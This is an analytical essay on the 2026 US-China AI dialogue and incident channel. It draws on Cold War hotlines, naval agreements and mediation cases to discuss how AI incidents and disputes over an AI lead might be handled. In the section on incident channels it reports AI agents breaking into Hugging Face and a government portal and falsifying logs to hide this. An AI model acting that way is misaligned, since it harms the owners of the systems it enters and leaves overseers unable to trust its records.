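President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. A few days later, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found that in their accounts of the summit, Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine. The American omission of AI fits that pattern. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was talking publicly about AI discussions with China at the time, so the omission doesn't mean that Washington was unwilling to hold them.

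The next meeting took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the dialogue. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

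Trump and Xi endorsed the idea in Washington a few days later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) contains the American text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese one. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text.

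| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes | No mention |

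The difference in names is mostly harmless, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But it could cause trouble in a detailed agreement, where a lawyer who read "SI incident" in the usual sense would conclude that an accident with today's systems didn't count.

According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments plan to speed up this work. In a crisis that already involved bombers and missile silos, this memorandum could matter more than the AI channel.

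On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes points out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that China's public summary of the September agreement did not include those subjects.

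### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives only Bessent's account of the agreement.

Bessent first described the understanding as being that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not cover that or a cyber operation against a data centre. Any written version would have to make clear which he meant.

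The broader requirement for human involvement goes further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It could reduce the risk of two automated systems starting a war by reacting to each other. But it would do little to prevent an attack over an AI lead, because a president who ordered one after weeks of argument with his advisers would have met the requirement.

The second round of the new dialogue was separate from the summit. On 24 November Caixin (2026), a Chinese news outlet, still described it as due that month, and United Daily News gave the date as 27 November. It is unclear whether officials met that day. The dialogue's known results therefore date from September, when the two sides agreed to create an incident channel and to meet again.

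### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel needs people at each end, a rule for when to call, some understanding of what the caller must disclose, and a procedure for what follows. The OpenAI incidents of summer 2026 show why these are harder to set up than the phone line itself. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

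The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, the same delay would have meant that the laboratory knew about the attack for days while the American government had nothing to tell Beijing.

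OpenAI would then have to inform Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. He thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to notify the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

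An agent that went through a Chinese laboratory's files without damaging anything would meet Triolo's trigger but not Chan's, yet Beijing could mistake the intrusion for spying or preparation for sabotage. A low threshold would therefore be better for preventing war, but it would also produce many more calls, and officials who receive many trivial warnings may start to ignore them.

An American official would next have to call someone in China who could understand the problem and act on it. Triolo suggested technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The caller might share the addresses of the servers involved, the times of the intrusion and a way to recognise the agents, so the Chinese laboratory could find and block them. Triolo added that whether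 the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, raised many of the same problems from the Chinese side in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cited someone involved in the negotiations as saying that there had been too little time in September to settle details. It wanted rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report. It also wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control.

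| Question | What outside experts and commentators propose | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Who calls? | Technical staff, with leaders involved in the gravest cases | Either side may warn the other |
| What triggers a call? | Unauthorised access by an agent, or serious harm | A "serious" incident, without a definition |
| How soon? | Within an agreed time limit | "Promptly" |
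| What must the caller disclose? | Limited technical information | Nothing specific |
| What happens next? | A shared procedure for responding | Nothing |
| What if a side stays silent? | Some agreed consequence | Nothing |

Most of the table's last column is blank or nearly blank. Berkowitz (2026) noted the lack of a trigger in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Bessent did not give one in his speech. The governments may have settled more in private, and they might reasonably keep the names of duty officers secret. But AI companies would have to know what to report, so at least the threshold would have to be known outside government.

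### The hotline of 1963

Some commentators compare the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to send, decode and translate, and both men had resorted to public broadcasts. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 to set up the line and opened it that August. It connected the Pentagon to Moscow and used written text so that leaders would be less likely to speak rashly or be misinterpreted. Each side wrote in its own language. Operators sent test messages every hour, and each government had to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

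The hotline was most useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers in the Mediterranean launched aircraft to help it. Soviet commanders could have thought the aircraft were going to bomb Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, where they were going and why, and Kosygin passed the message on to Cairo.

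Supporters of an AI channel hope it would work the same way, with one side explaining a frightening event before the other reacts. Johnson's message worked partly because the Soviets could watch the aircraft and see that they flew where he had said they would. The line had no such effect in December 1979, when President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter considered false.

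The 1963 memorandum didn't define an emergency either, so the AI channel may still work without a definition. But the memorandum set up a line for two leaders, who could judge for themselves what was urgent. A channel that relies on engineers and duty officers needs clearer instructions. Washington and Moscow agreed on clearer instructions in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that risked a nuclear detonation and war.

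The closest precedent in technology dates from 2013, when the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk centres to exchange warnings about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. Russia received the message and continued to deny that it had interfered.

### Incidents at Sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and their crews sometimes pointed guns at each other or tried to force each other off course. Over two days in May 1967, an American destroyer collided with two Soviet destroyers in the Sea of Japan. The two navies wanted to stop this before someone opened fire, and in May 1972 their governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement.

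Under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, captains must keep clear of the other side's formations. They must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Ships use agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres, and the two sides give several days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés. Officers from both navies review the year's incidents at an annual meeting, away from the press.

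Serious incidents became much rarer, though they didn't stop. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over whether the American ships had a right to be there. The agreement didn't settle that question or limit how many ships either side could build. Its modest scope probably helped it survive, because naval officers could keep meeting while their governments quarrelled about nearly everything else.

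Washington and Beijing could try something similar for AI by listing acts that each would avoid, such as planting malware in the cooling or power systems of data centres. These rules would be harder to enforce than those for ships, because captains can see each other's ships but hackers try to stay hidden. They would work better for AI agents that stray into foreign networks than for deliberate attacks such as sabotaging a rival's training run, because neither side gains from an accident, just as neither captain gains from an accidental collision.

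### When nobody answered

The United States and China already have several crisis lines, but their record is poor. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called the bombing a mistake. The two governments had agreed on a presidential hotline the year before, but when President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, Jiang did not speak to him for about a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan island, and American diplomats in Beijing spent hours trying to reach anyone who could discuss it.

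A defence hotline followed in 2008. In August 2022, after Pelosi's trip to Taiwan, China cancelled several kinds of military talks, including the maritime ones. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, then asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for dialogue.

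These were not technical failures. Chinese officers have little freedom to speak before the party leadership has decided what to say. Many specialists also think Chinese leaders use silence to protest, and that those leaders suspect crisis lines mainly make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. If the specialists are right, Beijing might not answer an AI channel when it was most needed.

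The lines have sometimes worked. In October 2020, after intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack, General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, called his Chinese counterpart and assured him that none was coming. The maritime talks have also resumed. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai in November 2026 for that year's second working group meeting and annual session, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

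An AI channel would be more likely to work if duty officers could exchange technical facts without asking permission each time. Hourly tests would also help. On the Moscow line, they kept the equipment working and got people at both ends used to answering.

### False alarms and real leads

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that an incident like the OpenAI hacks was not a deliberate attack. How much a call between the two governments would help depends on what information the caller shares.

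In the earlier example, a tense month and a suspicious clue left Chinese investigators 71 per cent sure that a fault was sabotage. Suppose that an innocent government would always deny responsibility and a guilty one would deny it nine times in ten. A denial then brings the figure down only to 69 per cent. Suppose instead that Washington supplies detailed logs, which an innocent government would always do but a saboteur only one time in ten. The figure falls to 20 per cent, which is where it stood before anyone found the clue. (A saboteur who had prepared false logs in advance could exploit this, so investigators would have to check them.)

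A channel that carried evidence could therefore prevent some wars that would start by mistake, but it would not solve the commitment problem. In the scenario of a suspected Chinese breakthrough in 2028, a company has automated its research, perhaps exactly as it planned, and Washington fears what China will do with the result. No agent has escaped and no network has failed, so none of the triggers that Triolo and Chan suggest would apply. Nothing that either government has published obliges China to discuss the breakthrough.

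American officials could still use the channel to ask whether the report was true. If Chinese officials said that the company was exaggerating, those who believed the informer would suspect a lie. Confirming the report might bring on the attack that China wanted to avoid.

Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Agreed tests could give each country a better idea of the other's models. But Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices, which would show how a company tests its models but not the results. Testing before release would also miss any model that a company kept for its own research. Any promise about such models would have to be verified, and neither country has a way to do that yet.

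### Chip controls and the politics of the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new controls extend to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that they had ordered few. He insisted that the understanding on human involvement had nothing to do with competition over AI.

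That is true of a rule about who gives the order to fire, but less true of the relationship as a whole. Washington is building a channel to calm Chinese fears about accidents, while its new controls add to Chinese fears about the balance of power. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes warm words between the presidents but no settlement of the dispute over chips.

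The governments also disagree about what the talks are for. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

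China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but is willing to keep talking to Washington, Guo said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 13 November Wang Yi, the foreign minister, called for more dialogue on AI and objected to overusing security to justify restrictions, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). An incident channel suits both positions because it neither creates global rules nor blocks them. Limits on AI development would be much harder to reconcile with both.

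Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is difficult because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

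Chan also thinks Trump approved the talks partly because he is confident that the United States is ahead. In May, Bessent similarly doubted that there would be any discussions if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In July, Chinese commentators instead took the American request for talks as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead, Asia Times (2026) reported.

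If Bessent is right about his own government, Washington would have little interest in talking after a Chinese breakthrough, when its motive to attack would be strongest. This is a good reason to agree on staff, thresholds and procedures while American officials still feel secure.

Another weakness is that the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. This gives AI the attention of two senior officials who meet often and can reach their presidents, but neither Bessent nor He Lifeng runs an agency that investigates cyberattacks. A quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

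## What third-party mediation could add

A third party can sometimes help when one government won't answer a crisis line, or when officials suspect that computer logs sent over it are forged. A mediator is an outsider who helps two sides settle a dispute but can't impose a result. Mediators have worked in many international crises, including some between nuclear powers, but a dispute over an AI lead would be new to them.

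### What a mediator can do

| What the mediator does | Cause of conflict it addresses | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Carries messages | The two sides aren't talking, or neither wants to be the first to speak | The listener may not believe the message |
| Establishes facts | One side misjudges what happened or how strong its rival is | The facts may confirm the fear |
| Proposes terms | A leader can't accept the rival's offer without looking weak | Some disputes have no terms that both sides prefer to fighting |
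| Offers guarantees | A rising state can't bind itself to keep its promises | The guarantor may be too weak to punish a breach |

Establishing the facts helps most when the fear of a shift in power is unfounded. In the earlier example, attacking was the better choice if the shift was more than about 44 per cent likely. Suppose a government puts the chance at 50 per cent and is about to attack. An inquiry that it trusts completely will find half the time that no shift is coming, and the government will then hold back, which halves the risk of war.

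Suppose instead that the government sees a one-in-three chance of the shift, so it would wait if there were no inquiry. If an inquiry confirms the shift, the government attacks, so holding the inquiry raises the risk of war from zero to one in three. The commitment problem remains even when an inquiry corrects a mistake, because facts can't make a rising rival's promises believable.

A mediator that confirms such a fear must therefore offer something else. It could hold assets that the stronger state would lose if it broke its word, like the chips that Patell and Guest propose keeping abroad. But no third country could force the United States or China to do anything.

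### When each side believes a mediator

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight if there was no settlement. Galtieri replied that the British wouldn't. He was wrong, but he had some reason to doubt Haig, who sympathised with Britain and would have given the same warning even if he had thought the British were bluffing.

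Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a neutral mediator has much the same problem. In his model, one side must decide how much to concede to a rival that may or may not be willing to fight. The mediator has some information about the rival that isn't fully reliable.

Suppose the mediator's information suggests that the rival probably won't fight. If the mediator says so, the first side concedes less, and the chance of war is 20 per cent using the numbers from Kydd's illustration. If the mediator lies and says that the rival probably will fight, the first side concedes more, and the chance falls to about 3 per cent. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore give the same warning whatever the truth is, and the first side, knowing this, will ignore the warning.

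A mediator who also wants the first side to do well has a reason not to frighten it into needless concessions. With the same numbers, honesty becomes the mediator's better choice only if the mediator cares about the stake almost 80 per cent as much as the first side does. Kydd uses this reasoning to explain why Slobodan Milosevic gave way over Kosovo in June 1999, after Russian officials, who were sympathetic to Serbia, told him to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. He acknowledges that another scholar disputes this account.

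If Kydd is right, Washington would sooner believe a close ally than a neutral country that said China was ready to fight, and Beijing would sooner believe Pakistan than Switzerland if told the same about the United States. Two mediators, one friendly to each side, might work better than one neutral mediator. But a country's friends often know least about its enemies. Haig understood the British partly because he was close to them, and Galtieri distrusted him for that closeness.

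The model covers only claims about a rival's willingness to fight, which a listener can't easily check. A mediator can have other reasons to be honest. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic mediators risk more by deceiving people because their own press may expose them. The mediator's motives also matter less if both sides can examine the technical evidence themselves.

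### How well mediation has worked

Much of the statistical evidence comes from the International Crisis Behavior project, a database of crises since 1918. *Mediation style and crisis outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) used its records up to 2001 to compare three styles of mediation. In facilitation, the mediator keeps the two sides talking and helps them share information. In formulation, the mediator proposes solutions. In manipulation, the mediator also uses rewards and threats.

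Druckman and Waters (2006), in *Research Digest*, report that manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the two sides reached a formal agreement and whether the crisis subsided. Facilitation did most to reduce tension afterwards. Formulation also helped to produce agreements but, surprisingly, did not reduce tension. They suggest combining manipulation, to get through the immediate danger, with facilitation, to build goodwill.

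That combination would be hard to arrange between Washington and Beijing. A mediator can offer aid to a small country or threaten to withhold it, but nobody has rewards or threats large enough to sway the United States or China. A mediator would have to rely mainly on the gentler styles, which have a weaker record of stopping a crisis.

Simple success rates are also misleading, because governments choose when to accept a mediator. They tend to accept one when a deal is already within reach, or when one side wants to use the talks for another purpose, such as gaining time. President Carter gets much of the credit for the peace between Egypt and Israel that followed the Camp David talks of 1978, but Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, points out that President Sadat of Egypt had already taken a great political risk by going to Jerusalem the year before. After allowing for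 the way governments choose when to accept mediation, Beardsley still found that it helps, provided that neither side is stalling.

Stalling would be a serious danger in a dispute over AI. If a Chinese company were six months from AGI and its government wanted to reach it, Beijing would have a strong reason to accept talks and prolong them for six months. The same would be true of Washington if an American company were ahead.

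Mediated agreements may also be fragile. Beardsley (2008) argues in *Agreement without Peace?* that a mediator can create artificial reasons to settle, which weaken as the mediator's influence fades and the two sides' demands change. He tested this on crises from 1918 to 2001 and, according to Pospieszna and Schneider (2011), found that conflict was less likely to return in the first few years after a mediated crisis but more likely in the long run.

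Scholars still disagree about whether heavy pressure from mediators makes peace less stable. *Sticks and carrots for peace* (Ruhe and Volg, 2021) re-examined the evidence and disputed the theory behind the claim. Beardsley replied in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021), accepting that lighter mediation does less for lasting peace than he had first reported.

A temporary agreement over AI would be of little use if the leader's advantage kept growing, because the agreement would fail just when the weaker state could no longer defend itself.

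Recent crises are also harder to mediate because of "gray zone" conflict, in which states hide their responsibility or act through proxies to stay below the level of open war. *From Crisis Management to Conflict Resolution in Mediated International Crises* (Wilkenfeld and Quinn, 2019) gives preliminary estimates that the chance of a formal agreement is about 35 per cent in crises without proxies and 13 per cent in crises with them, even though mediators were more likely to be involved when there were proxies. Covert sabotage of a data centre would fit this pattern well, since a government that denies the sabotage can't easily negotiate about stopping it.

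### Whether a mediator can act early

The political scientist William Zartman argues in *Ripeness* (2000) that talks succeed only when a dispute is "ripe". Each side must feel trapped in a painful deadlock and unable to win by escalating, and both must think a negotiated way out is possible. These conditions don't guarantee a settlement. Chester Crocker, an American diplomat who mediated over Angola and Namibia for years, thought that conflict became ripe only in the second half of 1987, when fighting was approaching a stalemate.

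This counts against mediation over an AI lead before anyone has attacked. Zartman calls preventive diplomacy "unpromising" because ripeness is hard to achieve so early. The leading state isn't in pain, since it expects to win, and the trailing state doesn't think it is in a deadlock if it believes an attack would still work. In the imagined 2028 case, the dispute might look ripest after the first exchange of sabotage, when each side had been hurt and neither had gained much. By then each would also have revealed what it could do to the other.

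However, Zartman's theory depends on what leaders perceive, and they can perceive a deadlock before much damage has occurred. In South Africa between 1990 and 1994, both sides negotiated because they saw a catastrophe coming, not because of the casualties so far. Two governments that both expected an attack on data centres to end in nuclear war could negotiate for the same reason.

A third party can also do useful work beforehand. Zartman (2001), in *The Timing of Peace Initiatives*, says that inaction is not excused because a conflict is not yet ripe for negotiation, and that a third party can make itself an indispensable channel for later talks. Zartman and de Soto, in *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, list preparing to mediate later as one step to take. Deciding in advance who would investigate an alarm requires much less agreement than settling who may build AGI.

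### The Dogger Bank inquiry

In October 1904 a Russian fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan. One night near the Dogger Bank, its crews mistook British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire, sinking one boat and killing two fishermen. The British navy prepared for war and shadowed the fleet. The Russian admiral insisted that torpedo boats had been there.

France, which was Russia's ally and had recently settled its own disputes with Britain, encouraged a peaceful solution. Within a week Britain and Russia had agreed to an international commission of inquiry. The Hague Convention of 1899 provided for such commissions only in disputes that didn't involve honour or vital interests, but the two governments agreed to one even though their dispute plainly involved honour.

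Five admirals, one each from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, heard witnesses in Paris. In February 1905 they reported that there had been no torpedo boats, and most of them thought the shooting unjustified. They added that their findings did not discredit the Russian admiral's ability or humanity. Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation.

The inquiry established what had happened, and each government could accept the result without relying on the other's account. The promise of an inquiry probably did more to keep the peace than the report, because the danger had largely passed by the time the admirals met. But the admirals did not have to address the larger rivalry between Britain and Russia in Asia, which the two countries took up in a separate agreement in 1907. Neither country had wanted a war in 1904, and the dispute over the fishing boats was unrelated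 to which empire was growing stronger.

### U Thant in the Cuban missile crisis

On 24 October 1962 U Thant, the acting Secretary-General of the United Nations, sent the same appeal to Kennedy and Khrushchev. He asked the Soviet Union to stop sending arms to Cuba and the United States to suspend its naval blockade for two or three weeks while they talked. Khrushchev accepted, but Kennedy declined because Soviet crews would have kept preparing the missiles already in Cuba.

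The Americans then suggested a narrower appeal, and U Thant sent it the next day. He asked Khrushchev to keep Soviet ships away from the blockade for a short time, and Kennedy to avoid a confrontation with them. Both agreed. The appeal gave Khrushchev a way to hold his ships back at the request of the United Nations instead of under an American threat. It didn't cause the retreat, because most of the Soviet ships carrying weapons had already stopped or turned back.

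Kennedy also had a more ambitious plan for U Thant in reserve, which Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, disclosed in 1987. An intermediary was ready to ask U Thant to propose that the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles from Cuba and the United States withdraw its own from Turkey. Kennedy could then have accepted a United Nations proposal that he would have found hard to make publicly himself.

He didn't need it, because the two governments settled the crisis directly, with a secret promise about the missiles in Turkey. U Thant flew to Havana to arrange inspections, but Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so American ships and aircraft had to check the departing missiles at sea. The crisis left the nuclear competition unresolved, and the Soviet Union spent the following years catching up.

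### Carter in North Korea

The North Korean crisis of 1994 is a much closer parallel to the problem of a preventive attack. That spring, North Korea removed fuel containing enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Pentagon had a plan to bomb the site, but the defence secretary, William Perry, preferred to start with sanctions. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war.

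Jimmy Carter, by then a private citizen, went to Pyongyang in June with President Clinton's consent. On 16 June, officials at the White House were discussing whether to send more troops to South Korea when Carter telephoned to say that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, would freeze the nuclear programme and let inspectors stay. Carter then announced the offer on CNN, which made it much harder for Washington to keep preparing for a confrontation.

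Some officials were furious and thought Carter had gone beyond his role. Their distrust fits Kydd's argument, since Carter badly wanted to prevent a war and had a reason to exaggerate how much Kim was offering. The Clinton administration asked North Korea to confirm stricter terms in writing, including a promise not to extract the plutonium, and North Korea did so.

Carter had given Kim a way to back down without yielding to a threat, and had given negotiators more time. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Each side would act in stages, so that neither had to trust the other for everything at once.

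The freeze at Yongbyon lasted about eight years. The deal postponed a full check on any plutonium North Korea might already have had, and it did not stop a separate effort to enrich uranium. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of that effort in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Mediation probably helped prevent a war in 1994, but it did not remove the danger that had made the United States consider one.

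### The United Nations

The UN Secretary-General could do for an AI dispute roughly what U Thant did in 1962. The UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring any threat to peace before the Security Council, and the office can offer private help without a vote. The office has mediated between the United States and China before. In January 1955, Dag Hammarskjöld flew to Beijing to ask for the release of 11 American airmen whom China had jailed as spies. The General Assembly had condemned China, so he said he came on the authority of his own office, not the Assembly's. China freed the airmen that August, as direct talks with the United States began in Geneva.

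António Guterres has pressed for international rules on AI and set up an advisory body on it in 2023. There is no public sign that he has mediated between Washington and Beijing over AI, and his term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor would also lack investigators for AI incidents. Any member state can ask the Secretary-General to investigate a suspected use of chemical or biological weapons, with help from experts nominated by governments, but no such arrangement exists for AI.

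The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. Both governments can state their case there, but either could veto a demand for inspections.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel has 40 experts, no more than two from one country, who summarize existing research on the risks and benefits of AI. The assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's mandate covers only non-military matters and gives it no right to enter laboratories. The panel could help governments agree on what would count as evidence that AI had started to improve itself, but it couldn't tell Washington whether a particular Chinese company's AI had done so.

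The global dialogue brings together governments, companies and researchers. The assembly planned the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. A large public meeting is poorly suited to investigating secrets, and the dialogue is unlikely to gain a larger role for now because Washington is hostile to global governance of AI.

### Other governments and track 2 dialogues

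Individual states may be more acceptable mediators. Switzerland hosted the first official US–China talks on AI in 2024. Singapore has good relations with both governments, and in 2025 it brought together researchers from both countries who agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Pakistan carried the messages that led to Henry Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing in 1971, and it remains close to China. These countries have provided meeting places, contacts and discretion, but none has publicly offered to investigate a complaint about an AI lead.

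Track 2 dialogues, in which experts and former officials talk without speaking for their governments, have been more substantive. Scholars from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have been discussing AI and national security since 2019. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, had convened private meetings in Geneva the year before between Chinese experts and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2024 leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI systems, including that they should not copy or improve themselves without human approval.

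Such groups can work out what inspectors would need to see and test ideas that neither government is ready to endorse, but they can't make promises on their governments' behalf. Chinese participants may not be free to disagree with their government, and American ones may have little influence with theirs. Scientists who choose to discuss how AI might escape control are also probably more worried about that risk than the officials who would order an attack.

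### An illustrative procedure for early use

The precedents suggest how a mediator might handle an alarm before anyone attacks. The four-step procedure below is only an illustration, and neither government has proposed it. The two sides would have to agree on the steps in calmer times.

The first step is a confidential complaint. In the imagined 2028 case, Washington would tell the mediator that it believes a Chinese company has automated most of its AI research. It would have to name the project and say what evidence would change its mind. A vague fear that China was getting ahead would not be enough, since nobody could investigate it. China could make the same kind of complaint about an American company.

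The next step is technical fact-finding by a team of five, which could follow the pattern of the Dogger Bank inquiry. It would have one American member, one Chinese member, one from a country friendly to the United States, one from a country friendly to China, and a fifth acceptable to all. They would have 30 days to examine computing records, interview engineers and test the company's latest model. To protect secrets, they would answer the question in the complaint only with an agreed "yes", "no" or "unable to tell".

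Even an imperfect inquiry could help. Suppose American officials start by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that China has hidden a breakthrough. The team would answer "no" nine times in ten if there were no breakthrough, and three times in ten if there were one. A "no" would then lower the officials' estimate to 25 per cent, well below the 44 per cent threshold. The mediator would also have to be ready for a "yes", which would raise the estimate to almost 90 per cent.

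This is why the procedure needs a temporary halt to hostile steps, starting when the team begins work and lasting for a few weeks after it reports. U Thant's first appeal failed because it would have stopped the blockade but not the work on the missiles. A halt over AI would have to restrain both sides. The United States would suspend any sabotage and military preparations aimed at the project, and the Chinese company would pause the disputed work. Inspectors could monitor the data centre's power use, although they might miss work that the company had moved elsewhere.

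Talks would follow, and they could be short if the team had found nothing. If it had confirmed the breakthrough, the two governments would have to negotiate over what China would do with it. Possible measures include continuing inspections, assets held by a third country or shared access to the benefits. The Agreed Framework took four months to negotiate after Carter's visit. An AI company could make a lot of progress in that time, so each extension of the halt would have to depend on the disputed work staying paused.

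### Why either power might refuse

The accused government would have the usual objections to inspections, which can expose secrets and help an attacker choose targets. A rival could also file repeated complaints to slow down a successful company. If the breakthrough was real and the government hoped to win the race, it would have little reason to accept a pause.

The complaining government would also have reasons to refuse. A precise complaint might expose the informer who raised the alarm. It would also warn the rival that an attack was possible and give it weeks to copy and move its model. If the team found nothing, a president who still believed the informer would have a much harder time winning support for acting.

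Both governments also dislike outside interference in their security. Washington has voted against even a scientific panel with no powers of inspection. Beijing praises the United Nations but may still refuse to let a foreign team into its most advanced laboratory.

Both governments would have more reason to accept an inquiry into an accident, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network without orders, than an inquiry into a breakthrough, because the investigators would need to see much less. A few such cases could show the governments whether the investigators kept secrets and met deadlines before anyone asked them to judge a breakthrough.
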